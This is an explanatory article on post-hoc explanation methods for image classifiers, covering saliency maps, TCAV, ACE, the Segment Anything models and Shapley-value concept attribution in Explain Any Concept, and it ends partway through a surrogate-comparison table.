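# Explaining image classifiers with automatically segmented concepts

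## Heat maps, concepts and the cost of labelling them

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "shovel". It is almost always a neural network with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why it made a particular prediction. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanations, which they use to identify what in the image a trained classifier's output depends on, without changing the classifier. Some methods produce saliency maps, which are heat maps that score each pixel by its influence on the output. Others score concepts, which are visual elements a person can recognise, such as an object, a part or a texture.

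*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) compares a saliency map with a concept explanation for a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. A ResNet50, a widely used network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, classified the picture as a shovel. The saliency map marks the pixels that mattered for "shovel", which does little to explain the error. The concept explanation shows two concepts, labelled "dirt", which is common in ImageNet's pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The training images had probably never included an astronaut's trousers, and the network responded to them much as it did to ski pants. The labels are the researchers' interpretation of the image crops that activate each concept most strongly, and a reader can check them against the crops.

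Sometimes a location is enough to identify which object caused a mistake. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) took a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet50 also detected a cow. Their saliency map for "cow" fell on the one black sheep, which showed which animal caused the mistake but not whether the cause was the colour of its coat or something else about it. They suspected that the training data had too few black sheep, but the map alone could not confirm this.

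### Computing a saliency map

The simplest saliency map needs only derivatives. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. There, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels. The saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the largest derivative, in absolute value, among its colour channels $k$:

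$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_c(I)}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|_{I=I_0}$$

Backpropagation, also used to adjust the weights during training, computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass through the network. The method needs no annotation beyond the class labels. However, a derivative only describes the effect of vanishingly small changes to the image, and Fel and colleagues point out that the gradients of large vision models are noisy, so the map can misrepresent what matters.

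*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) moved the calculation from the pixels to the network's last convolutional layer. A convolutional network turns the image step by step into a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which records where some pattern occurs. For a chosen class, Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average derivative of the class score with respect to the map's cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, since those cells are likely to belong to other classes. For VGG, an older network, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells stretched over the whole image. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, whereas some finer pixel-level methods gave nearly the same picture for both classes. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a map this coarse locates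 the cat without making clear why the network predicted "tiger cat".

Both methods need access to the inside of the network. Masking does not: it hides part of the image, by a fill colour or otherwise, and records how the classifier's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, already covered portions of the input in this way to find the parts of a scene that mattered. RISE hides many parts at once, at random. It starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, switches each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid into a soft-edged mask the size of the image and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 such masks for a VGG16 network and 8,000 for a ResNet50. They ran the classifier on every masked copy and averaged the masks, giving each one a weight equal to the output it had produced:

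$$S(p) \approx \frac{y_1\, m_1(p) + y_2\, m_2(p) + \dots + y_N\, m_N(p)}{N\,\bar{m}}$$

Here $p$ is a pixel, $N$ the number of masks, $y_i$ the classifier's output on the copy under the $i$-th mask, $m_i(p)$ that mask's value at the pixel (1 if the pixel is fully visible, 0 if hidden), and $\bar{m}$ the average mask value. Soft edges aside, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this score as the mean output over the copies in which the pixel stays visible.

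LIME, a method from 2016, also masks parts of the image, but its units are superpixels. A segment is any region of one image marked out by a binary mask, and a superpixel is a small segment that an algorithm makes by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour, without knowledge of objects. LIME fits a linear surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the classifier, to the classifier's outputs on the masked copies. The surrogate's weights give the importance of each superpixel. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not capture the right regions.

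### Testing with concept activation vectors

All of these maps explain one image at a time. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, argue that viewers have to go through the maps one by one and draw any general conclusion themselves. In their example, the ears are brighter in one cat's saliency map than in another's, and the viewer has to work out how important ears are for the class "cat". Their alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures how much a named concept matters to a whole class, such as how much stripes matter to "zebra".

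The user collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images. The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activations, or outputs, of a chosen layer $l$. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) defines the concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$, as the vector perpendicular to this boundary that points towards the concept examples. If the classifier separates the two sets well, the layer encodes the concept.

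A network can encode a concept without using it for the class in question, so TCAV needs a further step. It computes the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

where $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$ and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, from that layer to the score of class $k$. The result is the rate at which the zebra score rises when the activations move a small step in the direction of "striped". It is the same kind of quantity as in a gradient map, with a concept in place of a pixel. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive: if it is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Any set of images yields some vector, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and accept the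 concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

To check TCAV, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, each with a different share of wrong captions. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions, reasoning that a network that still classified well must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. They also recruited fifty people online to look at saliency maps for two of the networks and rate how much the picture and the caption mattered. The participants got the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is a clear warning against trusting one's impression of a heat map, although the comparison with TCAV is not quite even. Kim and colleagues did not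 ask anyone to interpret TCAV scores, and they used only two types of saliency map, both gradient-based.

Later work has revised the details. A simpler recipe leaves out the linear classifier and subtracts one mean from another:

$$v_C = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

where $\mu^{+}$ is the mean activation of the concept examples and $\mu^{-}$ that of the others. *ConEx* (2026) adopts this form on the grounds that it is more robust to perturbations than a trained classifier. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, found a problem in the score itself, which counts signs and ignores sizes. When a concept has almost no influence, its derivatives lie close to zero and a tiny change in the CAV can flip them from positive to negative. More example images make the vector more stable, but the score may go on jumping between runs. Their remedy is to count a derivative near zero as roughly half a vote.

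### What the labels cost

Every version of TCAV requires someone to choose a concept and supply examples of it. This takes modest effort for a single concept. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, which was enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. The effort grows with the number of concepts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined five existing labelled collections into a general-purpose set called Broden. It covers 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part but only 47 textures, and most of the labels mark the concept pixel by pixel. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) puts the total at 1,197 classes. Bau and colleagues use Broden to find which concept each unit of a network responds to, and they acknowledge that a unit will score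 badly if its concept is recognisable but absent from the set.

Even if labels were free, people could test only the concepts they thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, note that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may fail to pick the right ones. Their method, which cuts candidate concepts out of the images automatically, showed that the most important concept for "basketball" in one ImageNet network was the players' jersey, not the ball. Someone who had tested only "ball", "hoop" and "wooden floor" with TCAV would not have learned that the jersey mattered.

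Another difficulty with existing labels is that the explanation depends on which labelled set is used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden. They computed CAVs for the same 32 concepts from each part and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.078, although the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well within their own set. With a simpler method, the concepts that explained "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard for one part, and plaything and road for the other. Since the classifier was the same, the difference must come from the labelled images.

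Concept bottleneck models depend even more heavily on labels. These classifiers first score concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone, so in their original form they need both concept labels and class labels for training. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, say this annotation takes enormous human effort and limits how far such models can scale. Some newer systems use language models for the labelling. Since 2023, others have taken their concepts from segmentation models such as Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects and parts in images it was not trained on.

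### Judging an explanation

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, judge explanations by three standards:

- faithfulness: how well the explanation matches what the classifier in fact relies on;
- intelligibility, which they call understandability: how easily a person can grasp it;
- computing cost: how much calculation it takes to produce.

A faithful saliency map can disagree with human judgement. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map will mark the road, and a test that compares the map with a hand-drawn box around the car will count this as an error. Measuring intelligibility, by contrast, requires human subjects. In an experiment with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised on average 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32. Most participants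 wanted no more than 32 concepts. The methods also differ in how much computation they need. A gradient map takes one backward pass, while a RISE map takes thousands of runs of the classifier. Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions, can take even more.

The standards often conflict. For example, Sun and colleagues say that larger superpixels make an explanation easier to read but less accurate. A surrogate model saves time but may behave differently from the classifier it imitates.

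There is no agreed measure of faithfulness. A common choice is the pair of tests that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE, deletion and insertion. Deletion works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the full image and note the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the pixels with the highest saliency to a constant value, such as black, and run the classifier again.
3. Continue down the ranking, a fixed number of pixels at a time, until no pixels remain.
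4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell as soon as the supposedly important pixels were removed. Suppose an image has four equal parts and a starting probability of 0.9. If the probabilities after each removal are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the area is about 0.21. A worse ranking that removes the unimportant parts first might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and the area would be about 0.69.

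Insertion runs the other way. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in order of claimed importance and measures the same area, which should now be large. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, the results were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

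RISE leads on both, although it builds its maps from the classifier's output on masked images, which is also what the tests record.

The two tests hide pixels differently for practical reasons. In the insertion test, an oval region revealed on a plain canvas may lead the classifier to predict "balloon". A blurred canvas reduces this problem because it has no sharp edges. In the deletion test, blurring a small region has little effect, since a good classifier can usually infer the missing detail from the surroundings. Sun and colleagues apply both tests to concepts, revealing or hiding whole concepts instead of single pixels. Their insertion test starts from a fully masked image.

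A masked image looks unlike the photographs the classifier learned from, whatever fills the masked area. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raises this concern about tests that remove parts of the input without retraining the classifier.

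## How candidate concepts are cut from images

To explain a classifier with unlabelled concepts, a method must first find image regions that might be concepts. It usually cuts a set of images into segments and treats each segment, or each group of similar segments, as a candidate concept, meaning one not yet tested against the classifier. If a segment joins an object to its surroundings, no later step can measure the importance of the object alone.

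### ACE: superpixels grouped by the classifier's activations

Ghorbani and colleagues built the first automatic pipeline of this kind in 2019. Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), is the one that singled out the basketball jerseys. It explains one class at a time, and in their experiments it used 50 images per class. The classifier was Inception-V3, another network trained on ImageNet. ACE has five steps:

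1. Cut each image into superpixels three times over, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse cut is meant for whole objects, the middle one for parts and the finest one for textures and colours.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, with grey padding around it, and record its activations in a late layer of the classifier.
3. Group segments with similar activations. The clustering algorithm, k-means, places 25 centres among the activations and assigns each segment to the nearest one.
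4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre and discard the others. Then discard clusters that are very small or that come from only a few images.
5. Use each remaining cluster as a set of concept examples for TCAV and compute its score for the class.

The three cuts give 145 segments per image, or 7,250 for 50 images, and at most 1,000 of these remain after step 4. The clusters have no names, so the user names each one after looking at its segments.

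Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people whether the clusters made sense. In one task, participants picked the one of six images that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Both scores are too close to the maximum to rank the two sources, but they show that the clusters are coherent. In another task, participants compared four segments of one ACE concept with four random segments from the same class, and chose the ACE concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They found it harder to name the concept in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so they agreed on the region but not on whether the concept was the whole or a part.

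To test importance, Ghorbani and colleagues applied insertion and deletion to whole concepts on 1,000 validation images. Showing only the five most important concepts recovered about 80% of the network's original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. These figures don't account for how much of the image the concepts cover. Five concepts with large segments may cover most of an object, and hiding that much would cause almost any classifier to fail.

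They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Patches of zebra skin, for example, were enough for the network to predict "zebra" without seeing the animal's shape.

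Most of ACE's weaknesses come from the segments. A segment's activations depend on its grey padding and change of scale as well as its content. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that comparing segments this way works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and proportion. Superpixels also follow colour, so a white dog and the snow behind it can end up in one segment. Some segments therefore mix several objects or mean nothing to a viewer. The clustering can also split a concept. For example, ACE returned calm, wavy and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores.

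Discarding outliers makes the clusters cleaner but loses information. If only one photograph of a police van contains grass, ACE drops the grass. That is reasonable when explaining the class, but the grass may be why the classifier got that photograph wrong.

Two later methods avoid segments. ICE, from 2021, uses non-negative matrix factorisation to break the network's feature maps into a few recurring patterns, and takes each pattern as a concept. CRAFT applies the same technique to the activations of rectangular crops, which need no padding. But both methods show a concept's location as a crop or a coarse heat map, without a clean outline.

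### The Segment Anything Model

Ghorbani and colleagues decided against using the better segmentation methods available in 2019. Neural networks for semantic segmentation, which assign every pixel to a class, needed more computation than superpixels, and most could not segment an image at several levels of detail. SAM, introduced in *Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023), made segmenting with a neural network far more practical. It is trained to outline whatever a prompt (a point, a box or a rough mask) indicates, without a fixed list of classes.

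SAM has three components. The image encoder is a large vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches. It converts the image into an embedding, a grid of numbers that describes the content at each location. This is the slow part, but it runs only once per image. The prompt encoder converts the prompt into numbers of the same kind. The mask decoder, a small and fast network, combines the image embedding with the encoded prompt and calculates the probability that each location belongs to the object. Once the embedding exists, each new prompt takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

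One point can refer to several things. A click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, and a network with a single output would return a blurred average of the two. SAM therefore returns three masks per prompt, which are often a whole, a part and a smaller part within it. During training, only the best of the three masks counts towards the error, which leaves the other two free to represent other readings of the prompt. SAM also gives each mask a confidence score, which is an estimate of its overlap with the true object. The measure of overlap between two masks $A$ and $B$ is intersection over union (IoU):

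$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if they do not touch.

Kirillov and colleagues tested SAM on 23 data sets that were not used to train it, with a single point as the prompt. SAM returns three masks for each point and ranks them by confidence. Its top-ranked mask was closer to the reference mask than the one from RITM, the strongest earlier interactive segmenter they tried, on 16 of the 23 data sets. When they instead chose whichever of the three masks fitted the reference best, SAM beat RITM on all 23. SAM had often produced the desired mask but ranked another higher. A concept method has no reference mask to choose by, so there is a good case for keeping all three masks at this stage.

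### From single prompts to a full set of masks

To segment a whole image, automatic mask generation prompts SAM with a standard grid of 32 by 32 points. SAM returns three masks for each of the 1,024 points, or 3,072 raw masks per image. Many are nearly identical, because dozens of points on the same car can each return a mask of the whole car.

The procedure then removes masks with a low confidence score and checks the rest for stability. SAM outputs a probability at each location, and a mask normally contains every location above 0.5. The procedure redraws each mask with a slightly lower and a slightly higher cut-off, and keeps it only if the two versions are similar. Masks with vague borders tend to fail because their size changes with the cut-off. Finally, non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping only the mask with the highest confidence score among those that largely coincide.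 The stability check is probably biased against concepts without a clear edge, such as fog or a patch of light, even though a classifier may depend on them.

Kirillov and colleagues used this procedure to create SA-1B, a data set of 1.1 billion masks on 11 million photographs, or about 100 masks per photograph. They also ran it on overlapping zoomed-in crops to improve the small masks. When professional annotators corrected all the masks in 500 of the photographs, 94% of the masks had an IoU above 0.9 with their corrected versions.

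That check covers only the masks that SAM produced. A separate test measured how well it finds the labelled objects in LVIS, a photo collection with over a thousand labelled kinds of object. A slightly modified version of the procedure reached an average recall of 86.9% for large objects and 81.6% for medium ones, but only 45.5% for small ones. Small objects are hard for other systems too, and a detector trained on LVIS itself scored 51.7% on them. A concept method that relies on SAM is therefore most likely to lack candidates for small details.

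After filtering, researchers still have to decide how to turn SAM's masks into candidate concepts, because the masks can overlap and leave gaps. Superpixels, by contrast, divide an image so that every pixel belongs to exactly one segment.

Overlapping masks make it hard to separate the effects of different segments. If the mask of a wheel lies inside the mask of a car, hiding the car also hides the wheel. A method can cut the wheel out of the car, discard one of the two masks, or keep both and record the nesting, as DSEG-LIME does with its hierarchy of segments. This choice also affects whether the method tests wholes or parts. Hiding a whole dog does not show whether the head or the coat mattered. If the method splits the dog into a dozen pieces, hiding any one may barely change the output, because the classifier can still recognise the dog from the rest.

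Masks can leave parts of an image uncovered, and these gaps are easy to overlook. If no mask covers the road beneath a car, a method that considers only the masks cannot show that the classifier relies on the road to recognise cars. The method can treat all uncovered pixels as one background segment, but it will then show only that something in the background matters.

Designers also have to decide how small a concept can be. The grid points are about 3% of the image's width apart, so a very small object can fall between them. Some small masks that survive the filters are specks that no viewer would recognise. A minimum size removes these specks, but also any small detail that the classifier uses, such as the badge on a police van. None of these decisions has one right answer for every classifier, and two explanations of the same prediction can differ because their designers chose differently.

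SAM 2, released in 2024, extended the approach to video and improved the masks for still images. In a comparison across 37 data sets, the average IoU after one click was 58.5% for SAM and 66.4% for SAM 2.1, which also ran more than twice as fast. The masks still have no labels, and a wheel in one photograph is not linked to a wheel in another, so a method that needs concepts for a whole class must group the segments itself, as ACE and later HU-MCD do.

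### Finding a concept by name

Another way to connect the images is to name the concept first and have the segmenter look for it in each one. Kirillov and colleagues tried this with SAM as a proof of concept. SAM could outline a wheel given only the words "a wheel", but it sometimes needed an extra click to find the right object. Grounded SAM, from 2024, combines SAM with Grounding DINO, an existing detector that accepts text. Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever matches the phrase, and SAM turns each box into a mask.

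SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, does both jobs in one model. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) designed it to take short noun phrases, such as "yellow school bus", as prompts. It returns a mask for every matching object in the image, whereas a click in SAM or SAM 2 selects a single object. Users can also draw a box around an example.

A model that takes names needs a way to return nothing when the concept is absent. SAM 3 calculates a presence score for the image as a whole, separately from the scores of the individual regions, and multiplies the two:

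$$s_i = \sigma(d_i)\,\sigma(p)$$

Here $d_i$ measures how well region $i$ matches the phrase, $p$ measures whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image, and $\sigma$ converts each to a value between 0 and 1. SAM 3 keeps a region if $s_i$ is at least 0.5. A region with a match score of 0.9 passes if the presence score is 0.8 (product 0.72) but fails if it is 0.4 (product 0.36). The two scores are separate because recognising a concept can require the context of the whole image, while finding its outline is a local problem.

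Carion and colleagues also trained SAM 3 on difficult negatives, phrases for absent things that an earlier version had wrongly outlined. Both steps made it better at judging whether a concept is present. On their own benchmark, which combines this judgement with mask quality, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and an estimated 72.8 for human annotators.

The presence score works well for ordinary objects but fails for some other phrases. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) ran SAM 3 on 15 test sets in which every image contains the prompted concept and, for comparison, on the names of ordinary categories. SAM 3 returned at least one region for 99% of images in the median ordinary-category set. It did so for only 2% of images when prompted with "camouflaged object" on COD10K, a collection of camouflaged animals and other hidden objects,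 and for none when prompted with "edges".

SAM 3 had located these things, but its presence score blocked them from the normal output. The model also produces a map of the whole image, which Wu and colleagues read before the presence score was applied. On COD10K, this map had an IoU of 0.473 with the correct masks, compared with 0.010 for the normal output, which includes the presence score. When they fixed the presence score at 1 and changed nothing else, the normal output's IoU rose to 0.469.

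The effect on "transparent object" was milder. Fixing the presence score at 1 raised the IoU from 0.585 to 0.806 on one collection of glass objects and from 0.234 to 0.703 on another. Wording also made a large difference. On the first collection, SAM 3 accepted "glass" in 93% of the images and "see-through object" in 1%, although its map was nearly as accurate for "see-through object" as for "glass". SAM 3 accepted the plain noun more often than the descriptive phrase in all 18 pairs that Wu and colleagues compared.

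Simply switching the presence score off is not a solution, because SAM 3 then outlines things that are not there. Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of error for several systems, including a version of Grounded SAM built on SAM 2:

| Segmenter | Returns a mask when the concept is present | Returns nothing when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3, presence score fixed at 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% |
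| Grounded SAM 2 | 82.8% | 38.4% |
| UNVEIL | 98.8% | 84.7% |

UNVEIL, their own remedy, trains a copy of the part of SAM 3 that produces the map, along with a separate presence score trained using images known to lack the concept. It needs labelled training images for each of its seven tasks. The left-hand column covers those same tasks, so UNVEIL's lead over the untrained systems comes partly from training on them. The prompts in that column are also mostly unusual, and SAM 3 would do much better on everyday objects.

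These results affect any explanation that starts from a list of concept names. SAM 3 may return no mask for "shiny surface" even when the image contains one and the classifier uses it, and the output would look the same as if the concept were absent. Trying a plainer noun is a quick check. Grounded SAM, by contrast, is more likely to add concepts that are not in the image.

### Who did the labelling

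Concepts from SAM come "without human annotation" in that the person explaining the classifier does not have to draw or label anything, but training SAM took a great deal of human work. Kirillov and colleagues first trained it on public segmentation data sets, then retrained it repeatedly as professional annotators produced more masks. In the first stage, the annotators clicked on objects in 120,000 images and corrected SAM's suggestions with a brush and eraser, producing 4.3 million masks. In the second, they added 5.9 million masks on another 180,000 images for objects that SAM had missed. These masks took about 34 seconds each, or roughly 56,000 hours for the second stage alone.

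SAM then generated the 1.1 billion masks of SA-1B by itself. The version that Kirillov and colleagues evaluated was trained on those automatic masks alone, but it still depended indirectly on human labels, since the model that produced the masks had learned from the annotators. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) treats the cost of human annotation as an obstacle to larger training sets and proposes a segmenter that does not need such annotation.

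Training SAM 3 required names as well as outlines. Its main training set pairs 5.2 million images with 4 million different noun phrases. People checked the first masks, and Carion and colleagues used those judgments to train language models that took over much of the checking, while people continued to correct the difficult cases.

SAM's annotators did their work once, and anyone can reuse it to explain a new classifier without further labelling. But explaining classifiers was not their purpose. Kirillov and colleagues told them to start with the most prominent objects and suggested that they mark things they could name or describe. SAM's masks therefore tend to match what people regard as objects and parts, which makes them easy to understand. A classifier may instead rely on a camera's colour cast or a faint pattern in the background, and SAM may not produce a segment for either. Superpixels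 are cruder, but they require no labels and cover every pixel.

### Images unlike the training photographs

The images in SA-1B are photographs that Kirillov and colleagues licensed. SAM also works on images from many other sources, and its 23 test sets included underwater pictures. However, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAM, without further training, did poorly on camouflaged objects.

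Unfamiliar vocabulary is a further problem for SAM 3. Carion and colleagues tested how well it placed boxes around named objects in two collections of data sets from outside its training material. With no labelled examples, it scored 61.0 out of 100 on ODinW13 but only 15.2 on RF-100VL, which includes specialised fields with their own terms. Ten labelled examples raised the RF-100VL score to 36.5, so sufficiently specialised subjects still require some annotation.

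It may be possible to automate part of this. In one experiment, Carion and colleagues left food and drink out of the training data, had SAM 3 generate masks for that field, and used the language models to filter out the bad ones. Further training on the remaining masks eventually worked about as well as training on masks that people had checked and corrected. But food photographs are ordinary photographs, and the approach could fail on images where most of the initial masks are wrong.

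Medical images are harder to segment. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) attributes SAM's ability to handle new images to the size of SA-1B, but training on more photographs does not necessarily prepare a model for X-rays or tissue slides. Neighbouring tissues can differ only slightly in brightness, and a diseased area may have no sharp border, so the stability filter may reject its mask. Researchers have adapted SAM for medical images, and one adaptation of SAM 3 also covers camouflage and shadows, which suggests that the standard models are not reliable enough on such images. Before SAM is used to explain a classifier of medical scans, someone with medical training would need to compare a sample of its masks with the structures that doctors recognise.

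## Explain Any Concept: Shapley values over the segments of one image

Sun and colleagues published Explain Any Concept (EAC) in May 2023, about six weeks after SAM appeared, and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. EAC explains one prediction for one image in three phases. First, SAM cuts the image into segments. Next, a small surrogate model learns how the classifier's output changes when some segments are hidden. Finally, EAC uses the surrogate to estimate each segment's Shapley value, which is its share of the credit for the prediction, and shows the user the image with only the selected segments visible.

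A concept in EAC is a segment that SAM outlines in the image, with no name and no link to segments in other images. The "any" in the method's name means nobody has to choose a list of concepts beforehand, but EAC can still test only the regions that SAM finds. *ShapBPT* (2026) raises the same problem with LIME and similar methods, which cannot refine their regions if the initial segmentation is inadequate.

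Sun and colleagues acknowledge that EAC works best on the kinds of image that SAM handles well. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, ran into this limit with breast ultrasound scans, where SAM found few medically meaningful regions. They switched to a version of SAM fine-tuned on medical images and prompted it at the places that Grad-CAM and LIME had marked as important. This gave better candidate regions, but a lesion that both methods overlook may never become a candidate.

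### Dividing the credit for a prediction

Suppose SAM finds a dog, some grass and a ball in a photograph, and the classifier gives the predicted class a probability of 0.90. With three segments there are eight ways to show or hide them:

| Visible segments | Probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.60 |
| Grass | 0.10 |
| Ball | 0.05 |
| Dog and grass | 0.80 |
| Dog and ball | 0.66 |
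| Grass and ball | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The importance of the grass depends on what else is visible. Showing it on an otherwise masked image raises the probability by 0.08, while hiding it from the full image lowers the probability by 0.24. Neither measure divides the credit properly among the segments. Together, the segments raise the probability by 0.88, from 0.02 to 0.90, but the gains from showing each one alone add up to 0.69, and the losses from hiding each one in turn add up to 1.08.

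The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on games in which players share a payoff, solves this by averaging. Imagine revealing the segments one at a time in a random order. A segment's Shapley value is the average rise in probability at the moment it appears, taken over all possible orders. Three segments have six orders. The dog comes first in two of them (a rise of 0.58), directly after the grass in one (0.70), directly after the ball in one (0.61) and last in two (0.74):

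$$\phi_{\text{dog}} = \frac{2(0.58) + 0.70 + 0.61 + 2(0.74)}{6} \approx 0.658$$

The same calculation gives 0.158 for the grass and 0.063 for the ball. The three values add up to 0.88, apart from rounding.

For a set $C$ of $n$ segments, the Shapley value of segment $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}\\ |S|=k}}\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big]$$

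where $u(S)$ is the probability of the predicted class when only the segments in $S$ are visible. The difference in brackets is the segment's marginal contribution to $S$. The inner sum and its fraction average the contributions over all sets of the same size, and the outer sum averages over the sizes. Sun and colleagues print the sizes shifted by one, which would leave out the fully masked image and appears to be a slip.

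According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that meets four conditions:

- efficiency: the values add up to the whole change in output;
- symmetry: two segments that always contribute the same amount get the same value;
- dummy player: a segment that never contributes anything gets zero;
- linearity: if the output is the sum of two scores, each segment's value is the sum of its values for the two.

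These conditions guarantee a fair division among the segments, but the result still depends on which segments are supplied. Suppose SAM returns two nearly identical masks of the dog, and the dog counts as visible whenever either mask is switched on. By symmetry, each mask gets half of the dog's credit. If the dog was worth 0.60, each mask is worth 0.30, and a patch of grass worth 0.35 ranks first. SAM's own filter removes most duplicates, but it can leave pairs that match less closely. To reduce the problem, Kong and colleagues discard the smaller of any two masks that overlap by more than 90%.

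The fill colour matters too, because it determines the starting point $u(\varnothing)$. Kong and colleagues found that one of their ultrasound classifiers classified a completely black image as benign with 96% probability. If such a classifier gives a real scan a 99% probability of being benign, and black is the fill colour, the segments' Shapley values sum to only 0.03, however much the classifier relies on the scan. Kong and colleagues therefore filled the masked areas with random pixels that matched the mean and variance of the data set. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) sorts the many versions of the Shapley value by how they represent a missing feature. Because of these differences, two tools that both report "Shapley values" may be measuring different things.

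### A surrogate that only has to handle one image

Each extra segment doubles the number of combinations. Ten segments have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which averages the marginal contributions over a random selection of combinations. EAC uses 50,000 samples. Sun and colleagues report that running the classifier itself on that many samples took more than 24 hours for a single image.

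Their way of saving time is a surrogate that they call per-input equivalence (PIE). A model that has to imitate the classifier on one image only, with different segments hidden, can be far simpler than the classifier. PIE's input is a binary vector $b$ with one entry per segment: 1 if the segment is visible and 0 if it is masked. A small learned map $h$ converts this vector into features, which stand in for the numbers that the classifier computes just before its last layer (2,048 of them in a ResNet50). The classifier's own last layer, $f_{fc}$, then turns the features into class probabilities:

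$$f'(b) = f_{fc}(h(b))$$

To train the surrogate, EAC masks random selections of segments, runs the classifier on the resulting images and records the probabilities. It then adjusts $h$ until the surrogate gives similar probabilities, keeping the last layer frozen. EAC can then evaluate a combination of segments with a small calculation instead of running the deep network again.

Sun and colleagues compared PIE with two other surrogates. One was a standard linear model. The other was PIE without the classifier's last layer, so that it had to learn that layer as well. They used ImageNet and COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The scores are the areas from the insertion and deletion tests, written as percentages, and the times are for the insertion test:

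| Surrogate | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet time | COCO insertion | COCO deletion | COCO time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 81.78 | 12.47 | 245 s | 87.08 | 13.71 | 252 s |
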